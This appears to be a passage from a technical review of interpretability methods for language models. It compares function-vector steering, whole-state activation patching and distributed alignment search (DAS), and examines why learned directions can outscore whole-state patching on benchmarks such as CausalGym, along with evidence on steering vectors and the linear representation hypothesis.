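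Shih and colleagues adapted the method to the quaternion task. They averaged each head's output separately for the two signs, summed these averages over the five most effective heads, and added eight times the difference between the two signs' totals at layer 12. The model then gave the next state implied by the edited sign in 64% of held-out cases, compared with 80% for the register edit.

The two edits differ in length and direction inside the model. The function vector edit was 2.19 times as long as the matching register edit, and their cosine similarity was 0.25. Between 6% and 13% of the function vector edit's squared length lay in the 16-dimensional register. Shih and colleagues conclude that this edit does not write directly into the register, although they allow that later layers might transform it into something that does.

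The measurements are also compatible with a partial write. A random vector would have about 0.4% of its squared length in a 16-dimensional subspace of 3,584 dimensions, so the function vector overlaps with the register far more than expected by chance. It contains roughly 0.56 of the register edit (2.19 × 0.25), along with a large component in other directions. That 0.56 might account for much of its success. Adding only the part inside the register, and then only the part outside it, could test this.

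The vector's 64% success rate suggests that it may do more than push towards one sign. From any quaternion state, two of the four moves lead to plus and two to minus, so a fixed push would succeed about half the time if the moves are balanced. Running the move-swap and conflicting-continuation controls on the function vector would test this directly, but Shih and colleagues report neither. This comparison therefore establishes that the two edits differ geometrically, but not that only one of them changes the state.

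### Natural activations in two word tasks

The researchers then studied two tasks that the models had not been fine-tuned for: putting verbs into the past tense in Qwen2.5-7B and translating English words into Spanish in Llama-3.1-8B. Nobody knows the update rule for these tasks, so the researchers tested a weaker prediction. If a function vector recreates the state the model naturally reaches when it does the task, copying that natural state should work at least as well as using the vector, and the vector should still work when scaled down to the size of the natural change.

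Each test prompt contained ten examples with shuffled answers, so "dog" might be paired with the Spanish for "cat". A matching prompt had the same examples with the right answers. The natural change is the difference between the final-token activations on these two prompts. Shih and colleagues intervened at layer 7 in Qwen and layer 8 in Llama. They chose the task, layer and steering strength because steering worked well with them on separate data.

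They measured how far each intervention raised the log-probability of the right answer relative to a fixed wrong one, and divided the average gain by the gain from a reference intervention:

E = average gain from the intervention / average gain from the reference

The reference intervention copies the final-token activation from the correct prompt at the chosen layer and every later one. It multiplied the odds of the right answer over the wrong one by about 82 in Qwen and 14 in Llama. It was almost bound to succeed, because it replaces the activation at the last layer, which determines the next token. Its effect provides a scale for the other results but gives little evidence about where the model represents the task.

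| Intervention | Qwen, past tense | Llama, Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Reference: natural activation at all remaining layers | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Function vector at full strength | 0.54 | 0.82 |
| Natural activation at one layer | 0.01 | −0.02 |
| Function vector at the size of the natural change | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Natural change for the same prompt, at full strength | 0.61 | −0.10 |
| Average natural change, at full strength | 0.61 | 0.09 |
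| Function vector for another task, at full strength | 0.67 | −0.03 |
| Random direction, at full strength | 0.18 | −0.32 |

The function vectors worked at full strength, which was 77 times the median natural change in Qwen and 26 times in Llama. At natural size they had almost no effect, and neither did whole-state patching at a single layer. So at these two sites, steering does not succeed by reproducing the activation that the model reaches on a correct prompt.

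The last four rows compare directions of equal length. In Llama, only the function vector for the task being tested helped. In Qwen, a function vector for a different task worked just as well as the correct one, which makes it hard to treat the past-tense vector as the model's own past-tense variable. These results cover only one task per model, so they cannot show whether Qwen and Llama differ in general.

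The researchers used a label-remapping test to check whether the vectors carry a general signal for "the correct answer". The prompt assigned the correct answer to one of two arbitrary labels, and the researchers measured the effect of steering under both assignments. A correctness signal should favour whichever label is correct. In Qwen, steering shifted the log-odds towards the second label under both assignments, by 1.41 when the first label was correct and by 0.78 when the second was. In Llama, steering had almost no effect when the first label was correct, and shifted the log-odds towards the first label by 0.48 when the second was correct. These results count against a correctness signal, but they are less informative about whether the vectors represent a task, because an instruction to translate into Spanish gives no reason to prefer either label.

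The researchers also added vectors at the usual layer and subtracted them at a later one. In all 14 cases, this eliminated the task-specific effect unless the subtraction came late, at layers 22 to 24 in Qwen and 18 to 25 in Llama. They found no sign that the model quickly turns the added vector into a task state that persists by itself. But the register edit would probably fail this test too, because a stored value can stay in the residual stream until a later layer uses it. Most of the edit's effect in the quaternion version passes through a connection in layer 22, so subtracting the edit from the residual stream at layer 15 should cancel that effect.

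### Whether the tests looked in the right place

The natural activation may have failed because the model had not finished forming its task state at that point. Shih and colleagues intervened at layer 7 or 8, but the heads that supply the function vectors are in layers 16 to 18 in Qwen and layer 13 in Llama, so the copied activation could not contain their output. The patch also left the shuffled examples in place at earlier tokens, where the heads could still read the wrong pairings afterwards. The function vector may work at early layers because it supplies what the heads would normally add later.

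Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, copied the last-token activation at one middle layer from a prompt with examples into a prompt without any. This preserved about 80% to 90% of the accuracy that the models achieved with examples, compared with 10% to 20% for no intervention. When the receiving prompt contained examples of a different task, LLaMA 7B still performed the copied task with 77% to 95% accuracy in three task pairings.

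*Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (Li, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) extended this to Gemma 3 and Qwen3 models. The copied activations mostly worked only at the token just before the answer, even though a probe could identify the task at nearly every formatting token. For two counting tasks, the copied activation recovered less than half of the accuracy that Gemma achieved with 32 examples. When a prompt combined several different tasks, the copied activation supported only the first. Li and colleagues suggest that models spread their representations of more complicated tasks over several tokens or layers. Shih and colleagues acknowledge that their one-layer patch cannot rule out a natural state at another token or layer.

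The factors of 77 and 26 also depend on what counts as a natural change. The change from shuffled to correct examples leaves out much of what examples do, because both prompts contain the same words. A shuffled list of Spanish words still suggests that the answer should be in Spanish. In Todd and colleagues' experiments, GPT-J got 39% of answers right with shuffled examples, against 5.5% with no examples. The lengths also appear to include steering strengths of 15 and 10. Without these multipliers, the vectors would be about 5 and 2.6 times as long as the natural change.

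Steering can succeed with smaller multiples when the vector comes from a broader comparison. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) used the difference in mean activations between prompts with correct examples and prompts with none. For English to Spanish translation in Llama-3.1-8B, these vectors reached 83% accuracy at strengths of roughly 5 or less. That figure is somewhat optimistic because it uses the best layer and strength for each prompt template, but it suggests that effective translation steering does not always require an edit 26 times the natural size.

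Shih and colleagues therefore have good evidence that an effective vector need not resemble the model's natural activation at the layer where it is added. It is still unclear whether the vector later comes to serve as the model's own task state. One could test this more directly by comparing steered and natural activations just after the selected heads have acted, and checking whether copying the natural activation works there.

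### Variables that researchers did not train in

The positive result has a different limitation, because training created the register. The model learned to write its state as text and to continue from that text. *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables* (2025) found that replacing intermediate numbers in a model's written working changed its later results as expected in most cases, so it is not very surprising that editing the internal copy of a written sign has a similar effect. The internal edit adds information about where the model keeps the value and how compactly.

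Models that do not write out their state may not have a running state to edit. In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) trained models to predict the order of objects after a series of rearrangements, without feeding the predicted orders back in as text. The models combined neighbouring moves into longer and longer blocks, in some cases after using a shortcut to narrow down the answer. The researchers found no evidence that the models updated a state one move at a time, so an experiment that looked for a running state in them would be testing the wrong algorithm.

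Behaviours such as refusal usually have no exact update rule, but a looser version of the test is possible. If a vector sets a variable that means "this request is harmful", the model should refuse the request, classify it as harmful when asked, and rank it above harmless requests when asked which ones need review. A vector that only makes the model refuse would fail the last two checks.

In *Hidden APIs in Language Models*, Ma, Luo and colleagues (2026) develop a systematic method of this kind to test whether several operations, such as comparing, inverting or verifying, draw on one shared state. They save an activation before choosing a follow-up operation, then compare activations by the model's responses to many possible operations. They don't have to name the variable in advance. The method identified the right design for 14 of 16 small transformers whose design they knew, but it reported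 a shared state in one of the 12 networks that had none.

In Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3-8B, a shared state gave the best result, mainly because it was a shorter description. Its predictions of later responses were only slightly more accurate than those of the alternatives, and were not very accurate in absolute terms. The average discrepancy was about 0.34 in Qwen and 0.33 in Llama, which is between a third and a half of the largest possible value, depending on the units. Ma and colleagues therefore limit their conclusion to the operations and alternatives they tested.

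## When copying part of a state changes the output more than copying all of it

In the word tasks that Shih and colleagues studied, a function vector changed the answer at a layer where copying the model's natural activation did almost nothing. Similarly, published scores for DAS, which copies only a learned subspace of an activation, are often higher than those for copying the whole activation. Whole-state patching therefore does not set an upper limit on the effect of DAS.

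### The puzzle in published scores

The best-documented case is a benchmark of 29 English grammar tasks that Arora, Jurafsky and Potts (2024), in *CausalGym*, built to compare interpretability methods. In one task the base sentence begins "The author near the senators", which the model should continue with "is", and the source begins "The authors near the senators", which calls for "are". The score is the change in the log odds of the source's answer over the base's:

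score = log odds of "are" over "is" after the edit − the same log odds before it

Each method picks one direction at each site. The benchmark takes the method's best token position in every layer and averages over layers. DAS came first at all nine model sizes, ahead of linear probes, the difference of means and four other methods. In the model with 31 million parameters, DAS averaged 5.82 and whole-state patching averaged 2.44, which correspond to multiplying the odds by about 340 and about 11. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, divided the DAS score by the whole-state score for each task and found a median ratio between 2.1 and 3.1 at every size.

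A second example is weaker. Tigges and colleagues (2024) reported a sentiment direction that scored 109.8% on a scale where patching the whole state scores 100%. When Tanyel and Ayvaz reran the code on the same model, they got 114.7%, with an interval from 85% to 137%. Because that interval includes 100%, the excess could be due to chance.

Tanyel and Ayvaz show that copying part of an activation can have a larger effect than copying all of it without isolating the concept any better, and that the training objective accounts for most of the excess they measured. Cleaner isolation could also raise the score, because an activation holds much more than the number of the subject, and some of the rest may make "are" less likely. A direction that carried only the number would leave out that interference and so have a larger effect.

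### How the parts add up

Let Δ be the source activation minus the base activation, and let w be the gradient of the log odds, meaning how fast they rise as each number in the activation increases. For a small change,

effect of copying the whole activation = w · Δ

effect of copying along a direction d of length 1 = (w · d)(d · Δ)

The second expression is a product because the edit moves the activation a distance d · Δ along d, and the log odds rise by w · d per unit of distance. Both expressions are first-order approximations, so they leave out any curvature in the model's response.

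If we split the activation into perpendicular directions, the effects of copying each one add up to w · Δ, the effect of copying the whole activation. So copying one direction can change the output more than copying all of them only if the remaining directions together move the output back.

Tanyel and Ayvaz illustrate this with an activation of two numbers. The source differs from the base only in the first number, so Δ = (1, 0). The output responds equally to both numbers, so w = (1, 1).

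| What the researcher copies | Change to the activation | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| The whole activation | (1, 0) | 1 |
| The direction (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 |
| The direction (0.924, 0.383), halfway between Δ and w | (0.854, 0.354) | 1.207 |
| The perpendicular direction (−0.383, 0.924) | (0.146, −0.354) | −0.207 |

The direction (1, 0) isolates the variable perfectly, and its effect is exactly 1. The halfway direction scores higher because it also raises the second number by 0.354, although that number is the same in both inputs. The perpendicular direction has a negative effect only because it cancels that increase, not because anything in the source was interfering with the answer.

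If w is (0, 1) instead, the output does not depend on the number that changes. Copying the whole activation then has no effect, but copying only the component along the direction halfway between Δ and w changes the output by 0.5. This is the dormant-pathway pattern that Makelov and colleagues described.

The largest possible excess depends on the angle θ between Δ and w:

largest effect of one direction / effect of the whole = ½(1 + 1/cos θ)

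At 45° the ratio is 1.207, as in the table. At 79°, where the cosine is about 0.19, it is 3.1. As the angle approaches 90°, the effect of copying the whole state shrinks to zero and the ratio grows without limit.

A learned direction is used for many pairs of inputs. To first order, its average effect is dᵀMd, where M is the average of ½(wΔᵀ + Δwᵀ) over the pairs. The largest eigenvalue of M is the largest average effect any single direction can have, and the eigenvalues add up to the average effect of copying the whole state. In the example, the eigenvalues are 1.207 and −0.207. The angle formula applies to the simpler case in which all pairs share one gradient direction, or all change the activation along one line.

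### Changing only the training objective

DAS is usually trained with cross-entropy loss, which reaches zero only when the model gives the label a probability of 100%. Suppose the model gives "are" a probability of 60% on the source sentence. An edit that reproduces the source run exactly would also give 60%, but an edit that gives 95% has a lower loss. Training therefore favours edits that make the model more confident than it is on the source sentence. Probes and differences of means do not favour such edits, because neither method uses the effect of the edit to choose its direction.

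Tanyel and Ayvaz tested this on 90 tasks in fourteen models ranging from 124 million to 32 billion parameters. The tasks cover grammar, sentiment, facts about entities such as cities, and completing sentences with one of two names. They kept 1,168 combinations of model and task, leaving out those with too few test examples or where the input had no clear effect.

They began at the readout, the activation at the last token after the last layer. Everything that affects the next token passes through it, so patching the whole state there has the same effect as replacing the whole input. They call this the total effect, T. They trained one-dimensional DAS with different objectives from the same random starting directions.

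| Objective | What training rewards | Typical effect at the readout |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | A higher probability for the source's answer | 1.64 to 3.00 times T |
| Squared error | An effect close to T on each pair | Within 3% of T |
| Distribution matching | Next-token probabilities close to those of the source run | 0.91 to 1.06 times T |

The ranges run over the medians of the fourteen models. Cross-entropy DAS exceeded T in 1,103 of the 1,168 cases.

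Tanyel and Ayvaz report that Bao and colleagues (2026) proposed distribution matching because they argue that maximising one answer's probability makes steering prone to overfitting. In their account, the method keeps the DAS swap but compares the model's whole next-token distribution with the source run's. Its medians were close to T, but individual cases ranged from −0.15 to 1.95 times T, so it does not guarantee a match on a given task.

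In tasks with only two possible answers, the median angle between the average change and the readout gradient was 79.7°, which implies a ceiling of about 3.3 times T. Using the angle measured before any training, the formula also predicted the largest effect the researchers could find, with a median error of 2.1% to 5.6% depending on the model. That range excludes Gemma-2, which compresses its final logits in a way that makes first-order estimates less accurate.

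*CausalGym*'s agreement tasks often change the noun as well as its number, for instance from "senators" to "minister", so the noun's meaning might have interfered with whole-state patching. When Tanyel and Ayvaz rebuilt the pairs to change only the number, cross-entropy DAS still reached 1.20 to 2.14 times T, compared with 1.17 to 2.09 on the original pairs. DAS also exceeded T in all 13 cases on held-out templates for the two-name task. The excess often disappeared on test sentences with a different construction, but exceeding T often seemed impossible there, since in about half of those cases the researchers could find no single direction that did so.

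The problem does not seem to disappear in larger models. In each of three model families, the excess was larger in the largest model than in the smallest.

### Sites where whole-state patching has no significant effect

A single token's activation inside the network carries only some of the information that reaches the output, so the effect of whole-state patching has to be measured at each site. Tanyel and Ayvaz measured it in six models with up to about a billion parameters, at every region of the sentence in every second layer. Cross-entropy DAS had a significantly larger effect than whole-state patching at 16,489 of the 18,221 sites that the change in the input could reach. The median gap at those sites was 0.14 times T.

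Copying one token's activation may understate its role if the model depends on information from two places together. The researchers therefore also measured how much copying that activation adds when they copy one other region of the same layer too, and used whichever value was larger on the training pairs. With this stronger reference, the count fell only slightly, to 15,998.

At 4,300 sites, DAS changed the output although whole-state patching had no significant positive effect, even by this stronger measure. A non-significant effect is not necessarily zero, but the upper confidence limits here were tiny, with a median of 0.001 times T. Most of the DAS effects at these sites were also small, with a median of 0.04 times T and nine in ten below 0.43 times T. At the remaining several hundred sites, a researcher could easily mistake the result for a real finding.

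Much of the excess involves attention. The last token takes information from earlier tokens in proportion to attention weights, which depend on the activations at those tokens. An edit can therefore make the last token attend to a word that would otherwise get almost no weight. Whole-state patching can do this only if the natural difference between the inputs contains a component that the attention heads respond to. A learned direction can add such a component even when the natural difference lacks it, just as the halfway direction changed the second number in the example.

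To measure this, the researchers held all later attention weights at their values from the unedited base run. Whole-state patching kept 90% of its total effect across sites, but DAS lost 58% of its excess. At the 4,300 sites, DAS lost 75% of its effect. The share varied by task and was much larger for long-distance grammatical dependencies than for subject-verb agreement. No attention layer follows the readout, so the excess there comes from the geometry alone.

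Changing the objective also changed the results inside the network, but the choice of target mattered more. Squared error with T as its target overshot the effect of whole-state patching by a median of 0.09 times T, nearly as much as cross-entropy did, because most single sites do not produce the total effect. When the target was the effect of whole-state patching at the same site, the result was close to that value. Distribution matching is a good remedy at the readout but a poor one elsewhere, because its target is the output of the full source run, which raises the same problem as using T. Of the 4,630 sites where whole-state patching had no significant positive effect, distribution matching produced an effect at 3,720, compared with 4,300 for cross-entropy.

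As expected, training with a loss that targets a particular effect size produces an effect of roughly that size. The size of a learned effect therefore cannot serve as a measurement of the network, because the researcher largely determines it by choosing the target.

### A three-step check

Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend that researchers report whole-state patching beside every learned effect:

1. Measure the effect of whole-state patching at the same site, alone or together with one other region, and give its confidence interval.
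2. Divide the learned effect by it. If the ratio is clearly above 1, attribute the excess to the direction that training chose, and do not count it as stronger evidence about the site.
3. If whole-state patching has no clear positive effect but the learned direction does, do not conclude that the network uses the site.

They also advise repeating the learned edit with attention held fixed. The whole check requires at most five edited runs per test pair at a site and no further training.

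The demonstration uses Qwen2.5-0.5B and the review "I thought this movie was sweet, I cherished it. Conclusion: This movie is". The source review has "vile" in place of "sweet" and "hated" in place of "cherished", and the answer changes from "great" to "terrible". The last row uses a different sentence: "I heard the doctor use the word vaccination and I felt very". All effects are given as multiples of T.

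| Site | Whole-state patching | DAS | Ratio | DAS with attention fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "sweet", layer 2 | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.62 | 0.30 |
| "cherished", layer 10 | 0.10 | 0.86 | 8.5 | 0.09 |
| Readout | 1.00 | 2.98 | 2.98 | 2.98 |
| "very", layer 12 | about 0 | 0.49 | none | 0.43 |

"Cherished" at layer 10 would seem a much more important site than "sweet" at layer 2 if we used only DAS, but whole-state patching reverses the order. With attention fixed, the DAS effect at "cherished" falls to about the level of whole-state patching. The last row shows that attention does not explain every such effect.

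Passing the check is not evidence that a direction is the right one. In the two-number example, copying along w itself, the direction (0.707, 0.707), also has an effect of exactly 1, yet it changes both numbers by 0.5. Copying along the disputed direction in Makelov and colleagues' three-neuron network also has exactly the same effect as copying the whole activation. Conversely, copying along the residual stream direction that they defended with evidence from unedited runs has a larger effect than copying the whole activation. Researchers can use the check to decide how much of an effect to attribute to the network, but they need other evidence to identify the variable.

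### Whether the whole state is the right reference

The comparison between a part and the whole uses measured outputs, but its explanation depends on the first-order theory. The theory is accurate at the readout, where the predicted effect of whole-state patching differs from the true value by a median of 0.05% to 3.8%. Inside the network, DAS exceeded the predicted ceiling at 4,894 sites, mostly through attention, and the predicted excess ranked sites only moderately well (an average rank correlation of 0.62). The theory therefore shows how an excess can arise at an internal site but does not reliably predict its size.

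Copying a single direction can also change the output less than copying the whole state. Suppose one pair of inputs changes the activation along the first coordinate, another changes it along the second, and the output for each pair responds only to the coordinate that changes. Copying the whole state has an average effect of 1, but copying any single direction has an average effect of at most ½. A similar shortfall occurred in the name-completion task with twenty different names, where even the best direction fell below T in every model and cross-entropy DAS reached only 0.15 to 0.23 times T. With a 16-dimensional subspace, DAS exceeded T again, reaching 1.13 to 1.60 times T. A score below that of the whole state may therefore mean only that the subspace is too small.

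Training with cross-entropy also failed to exceed T in 27 cases where the researchers had found a direction that did. In these tasks, the base sentence's expected answer, "ever", already had a probability below 1%, so lowering it further would have barely reduced the loss, although it would have raised the log odds.

The choice of reference is harder to defend when an activation holds two variables with opposite effects. Suppose the first raises the log odds by 1, the second lowers them by 1, and the source changes both, so that Δ = (1, 1) and w = (1, −1). Whole-state patching has no effect. Copying along (1, 0), the true direction of the first variable, has an effect of 1, which is the largest effect any direction can have. The attractive explanation is correct here, because copying only part of the state leaves out the second variable's opposing change. In the earlier case with w = (0,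 1), copying part of the state had a larger effect because it introduced a change that neither input contained. But Δ and w are at right angles in both cases, which differ only in rotation and scale, so effect sizes alone cannot distinguish them.

Tanyel and Ayvaz reply that the output receives only the net effect, which whole-state patching measures. That is a good measure of how much a site contributes on the chosen inputs, but it doesn't settle whether the site holds a variable that the model uses, since in the example it holds two. Better pairs of inputs would help more. If the source changed only the first variable, whole-state patching would have an effect of 1 and the disagreement would disappear. The rebuilt agreement pairs keep the noun's meaning fixed, though Tanyel and Ayvaz acknowledge that the pairs cannot separate grammatical number from other features of the plural form.

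Copying the activation at a single position also produces a run that mixes base and source states, so the run may itself be off-distribution. In Pythia-410m, copying the activations at two words changed the sentiment answer by about 120% of T, more than replacing the whole sentence did. The model may also combine information from three or more places, and the stronger reference covers only two. I would therefore treat a near-zero result from whole-state patching as a strong warning about a site, but not as proof that the model ignores it.

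The experiments used swaps between inputs and tested only base models, without instruction tuning, so the figures do not apply to steering a chat model's refusals. In most tasks, swaps along an untrained difference of means had effects close to those of whole-state patching.

### What the benchmark rankings measure

The *CausalGym* ranking mostly reflects which method is trained to produce a large effect. In the published tables, DAS beat whole-state patching in 251 of 261 combinations of task and model size, while the other six methods together did so in 112 of 1,740. Tanyel and Ayvaz rebuilt the benchmark's measurements in six models and compared DAS with whole-state patching at the positions where DAS did best. DAS's excess over whole-state patching at those positions accounted for essentially the entire gap between the two scores, so DAS had not gained its lead by finding better positions.

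They also found that the released code swaps the token positions of the base and source sentences, which matters on 19 of the 29 tasks. When they corrected this and reran the five smaller models, the difference-of-means score rose from 58–78% of the whole-state score to 96–98%, and probes did about as well. DAS stayed at 1.9 to 3.7 times the whole-state score. The swap had made the simple methods look worse than they were, and on these tasks they recover nearly all of the effect the network itself produces.

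Arora and colleagues had partly anticipated the problem. They ran control tasks in which the labels were arbitrary words, "dog" and "give", and subtracted each method's score on these from its score on the real task. In the largest model, with 6.9 billion parameters, this moved DAS from first place to third, with a score of 2.48, behind probes (3.79) and the difference of means (2.85). They concluded that much of DAS's advantage probably came from access to the model's outputs during training. But the control applies to a whole task, so it cannot show which sites are misleading.

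Some of the benchmark's scientific findings hold up better than the ranking. Arora and colleagues used DAS to trace how Pythia-1b chooses "any" after a subject beginning with "No", and reported that the information moves from the start of the sentence to the word "that", then to the auxiliary verb, then to the main verb. Whole-state patching shows the same path. But DAS also gives an effect of 1.1 to 1.4 times T at the word "No" in layers 6 to 8, where whole-state patching gives at most 0.06. Read literally, the DAS map would suggest that the model still relies on "No" after the information has moved on.

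Two other benchmarks mostly count how often the edited model gives the predicted answer. *RAVEL* (2024) tests whether a method can change one attribute of an entity, such as a city's continent, without changing the others. In Llama2-7B, a version of DAS trained on several objectives at once did best. *MIB* covers four tasks, including arithmetic and multiple-choice questions. It also ranked DAS first for locating causal variables, and found that features from sparse autoencoders were no better than individual neurons.

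Accuracy does not capture all of the excess effect. If whole-state patching already produces the right answer on every pair, an edit with three times the effect also scores 100%. When whole-state patching gets some pairs wrong, the larger effect can turn wrong answers into right ones. In Tanyel and Ayvaz's tests, DAS was significantly more accurate than whole-state patching at 8,800 of the 16,489 internal sites where its effect was larger, with median accuracies of 33% and 16% respectively. They did not recompute the *RAVEL* or *MIB* rankings, so it is unknown how much of DAS's lead on either benchmark comes from its objective. *MIB*'s name-completion task is less vulnerable because it scores the distance between the model's logits and the predicted ones, so an edit that overshoots should lose points.

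On *RAVEL*, researchers should often want copying part of a state to score higher than copying all of it. Copying a city's entire activation changes its language along with its continent, so whole-state patching fails whenever the test requires the language to stay the same. If copying only part of the activation passes such a test, that is evidence that the part isolates the continent from the language, which a large effect alone would not provide. Whole-state patching is a fair reference on these tests only for the attribute that is supposed to change.

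The same question now applies to methods that outscore DAS. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), which reports on a competition that extended *MIB*, describes substantial improvements from non-linear methods for locating causal variables. These methods may have found variables that a linear subspace misses, or training may have made their edits produce larger effects. The first-order theory does not cover non-linear parts, because they need not add up to the whole as perpendicular directions do. Researchers can still patch the whole state at the same sites and compare the results.

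## Steering compared across prompts, directions and strengths

Researchers usually name a steering vector after a concept, such as refusal or formality, because adding it produced more of that behaviour in a test, but the name implies more than the test showed. If a vector represents formality, adding it should make the model's output more formal on other kinds of prompts too, and doubling its strength should make the text even more formal without changing the subject. An arbitrary vector of the same length should have much less effect. Researchers can check these predictions from the output alone, by changing the prompt, the vector or the strength.

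Such names rest on the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that a trained network represents high-level concepts as directions in its activation space. *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, 2026) takes two more precise claims from a 2024 note by Chris Olah of Anthropic. "Composition as addition" means the network represents a combination, such as feedback in an informal style, by adding the vectors for its parts. "Intensity as scaling" means a longer vector represents more of the concept, or more confidence that it is present.

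### The same vector on different prompts

*Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (Tan et al., 2024) found that the effect of a single vector varied widely from prompt to prompt, and that incidental features of the prompts could account for part of this variation. For example, if researchers build a vector from multiple-choice questions on which the desired answer is usually option A, the vector may partly represent "choose A". This would help on new questions where A is the desired answer and hurt on the others.

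An average steering effect can hide differences between prompts. If steering raises the log odds of the desired answer by 1 on average, it may have raised them by 1 on every prompt, or raised them by 3 on half the prompts and lowered them by 1 on the rest. The second pattern is hard to reconcile with the claim that the direction represents the concept.

Tan and colleagues also found that vectors transferred better between prompts on which the unsteered model already behaved similarly. This is a problem in practice, because people mostly want to steer a model towards behaviour it does not normally show. *A Sober Look at Steering Vectors for LLMs* (2024) reports that steering tended to make models worse at other things, often by a lot, and that many papers did not measure this or underestimated it.

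### Detecting a concept and steering towards it

If a single direction represents a concept, it should be useful for both detecting and producing that concept. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested both uses at two layers each of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, with 500 concepts per layer. For each concept, another language model wrote responses that expressed it, and each method that needs labelled data received 144 examples, half with the concept and half without.

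The detection test asks whether a method can tell texts that express the concept from texts that do not. It includes hard cases that use a related word in a different sense, as a text about a river bank would be for the concept of banking. In the steering test, the model answers ordinary instructions while the method pushes it towards the concept. A language model then rates the answer from 0 to 2 on how well it includes the concept (c), follows the instruction (i) and reads fluently (f), and the overall score is the harmonic mean:

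score = 3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give an overall score of 1.5, and a zero on any of the three makes the overall score zero. A vector that makes the model repeat "Golden Gate Bridge" in reply to every question therefore can't score well. The researchers chose the steering strength on half of the instructions and scored it on the other half.

The difference of means was among the best methods for detecting a concept, but asking for the concept in the prompt steered the model best, followed by fine-tuning. Sparse autoencoder features did worse than the difference of means at both detection and steering. ReFT-r1, a new method that trains a single direction for both tasks, was the only vector method that came close to prompting and fine-tuning at steering.

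The success of prompting is weak evidence about directions, because a prompt is not a direction. The gap between how well directions detect concepts and how well they steer is more relevant, and Tanyel and Ayvaz's first-order theory may explain it. A good detector aligns with the difference in activations between texts with and without the concept, whereas a good steering vector aligns with the directions that affect the output, and the two can be very different. But a single direction can do reasonably well at both tasks when it is trained for both, as ReFT-r1 shows. The gap may therefore be due as much to how researchers estimate their vectors as to how the model represents concepts.

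Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found the opposite gap for single MLP neurons, each of which adds a fixed vector to the residual stream in proportion to its activation. The neurons usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, but their output vectors steered about as well as trained methods. A neuron reads its input with one set of weights and writes its output with another, so the architecture does not require the two directions to match.

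Shukla (2026), in *Behavior Is Not Representation*, tested statistically whether steering vectors encode concepts. If a vector encodes a concept, decomposing it into sparse autoencoder features should recover the feature for that concept more often than chance. Shukla tried four steering methods at five layers of Gemma-2-2B, using 950 concepts from *AxBench* and a security benchmark. The right feature was among the top 20 at most 0.4% of the time, and none of the 20 combinations of method and layer did significantly better than chance.

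This failure could be due to the features. *AxBench* takes its concepts from automatically written labels for sparse autoencoder features, and it also found that those features were poor at detecting or producing what their labels describe. If a label is wrong, a steering vector that captured the concept perfectly would still miss the labelled feature.

### One direction, four tasks

Hewitt challenges both parts of the hypothesis with experiments on ordinary language models. The first experiment is a search for a single vector v₁ and four strengths, each of which steers the model towards a different task and not the other three. One task is to write with negative sentiment, for instance about a weekly visit to the corner shop. Gradient descent finds the vector by making the desired responses more probable, with a penalty that limits how much the model's predictions change. The search succeeded,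 so a larger multiple of the same vector need not produce more of the same concept.

In the second experiment, v₁ and v₂ each steer the model towards a different task, but adding them steers it towards an unrelated third task instead of combining their separate effects.

A few ordinary units are enough to produce this. Let x and y be the amounts of v₁ and v₂ in the activation, and suppose that three later units each trigger one task:

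unit 1 = max(0, x − y)

unit 2 = max(0, y − x)

unit 3 = max(0, x + y − 1)

| What the researcher adds | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| v₁ | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| v₂ | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| v₁ + v₂ | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Strength can select a task in a similar way. The combination max(0, x − 1) − 2 · max(0, x − 2) + max(0, x − 3) equals 1 at strength 2 and zero at strengths 1, 3 and 4. A similar combination with higher thresholds would respond only to a greater strength. A large model has many units with different thresholds, and gradient descent can search thousands of dimensions for a vector that uses them.

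Hewitt anticipates the objection that vectors found this way are not natural features. The hypothesis is about concepts that a network represents, and an optimiser that can choose any vector may find one that corresponds to no concept. Hewitt replies that the usual alternatives have no better claim to be natural, because an average of activations in a high-dimensional space is also an odd object. Vectors found by gradient descent also steer better than differences of means, with fewer side effects. Hewitt argues that anyone who thinks the distinction matters should define naturalness and show that the definition excludes these counterexamples, but allows that such a definition may exist and that some directions may really be linear.

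The reply is a strong objection to the inference researchers most often make, from "this vector steers towards negative sentiment" to "this vector stands for negative sentiment". Hewitt's first vector would pass the usual steering test for four different concepts. But the reply gives weaker support to the claim that the network's own representations are non-linear. A vector trained to steer can do so well without being one the network itself uses, and the work on DAS showed how much the training objective alone can determine.

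There are also candidates for the definition Hewitt asks for. Grant and colleagues measured how far edited states lie from natural ones, and Makelov and colleagues checked whether a direction separates the relevant inputs in the unedited model. One could also record activations on ordinary text and see how far they extend along v₁. If they never come near three of the four strengths, the responses at those strengths are evidence about off-distribution states, not about how the model represents concepts when it runs normally.

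### Control directions that succeed and fail

Adding a large enough vector in almost any direction to a model's activations will change what the model writes. Researchers therefore compare the steering vector's effect with that of a control, typically a random vector of the same length added at the same layer.

*Steering the Language Axis* (Srivastav, 2026) reports a clear success in switching a model's output between English and Chinese. It steers along whichever of the main directions of variation in the activations best separates the two languages. At layer 18 of Qwen 3.5-2B, steering from English to Chinese made 99.4% of the output characters Chinese, compared with 2.7% for a random vector of equal length. Steering from Chinese to English left 0.1% of the characters Chinese, compared with 86.6% for the random vector and 89% with no steering. The direction clearly affects the output, but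 the English-to-Chinese result used a strength of 5, which moves the activation by five times the average distance between the two languages along that direction.

The random-vector control gave a more mixed result in *As a Language Model* (Maczan, 2026), a study of disclaimers such as "I'm just an AI". For each of three models, Maczan subtracted the mean activation when the model was not disclaiming from the mean when it was. Adding the resulting vector raised the share of answers with a disclaimer by 21 percentage points on average, and subtracting it lowered the share by 15.6 points. A random vector of equal length had little effect in Llama and Gemma but lowered the share by 25 points in Qwen, for unknown reasons.

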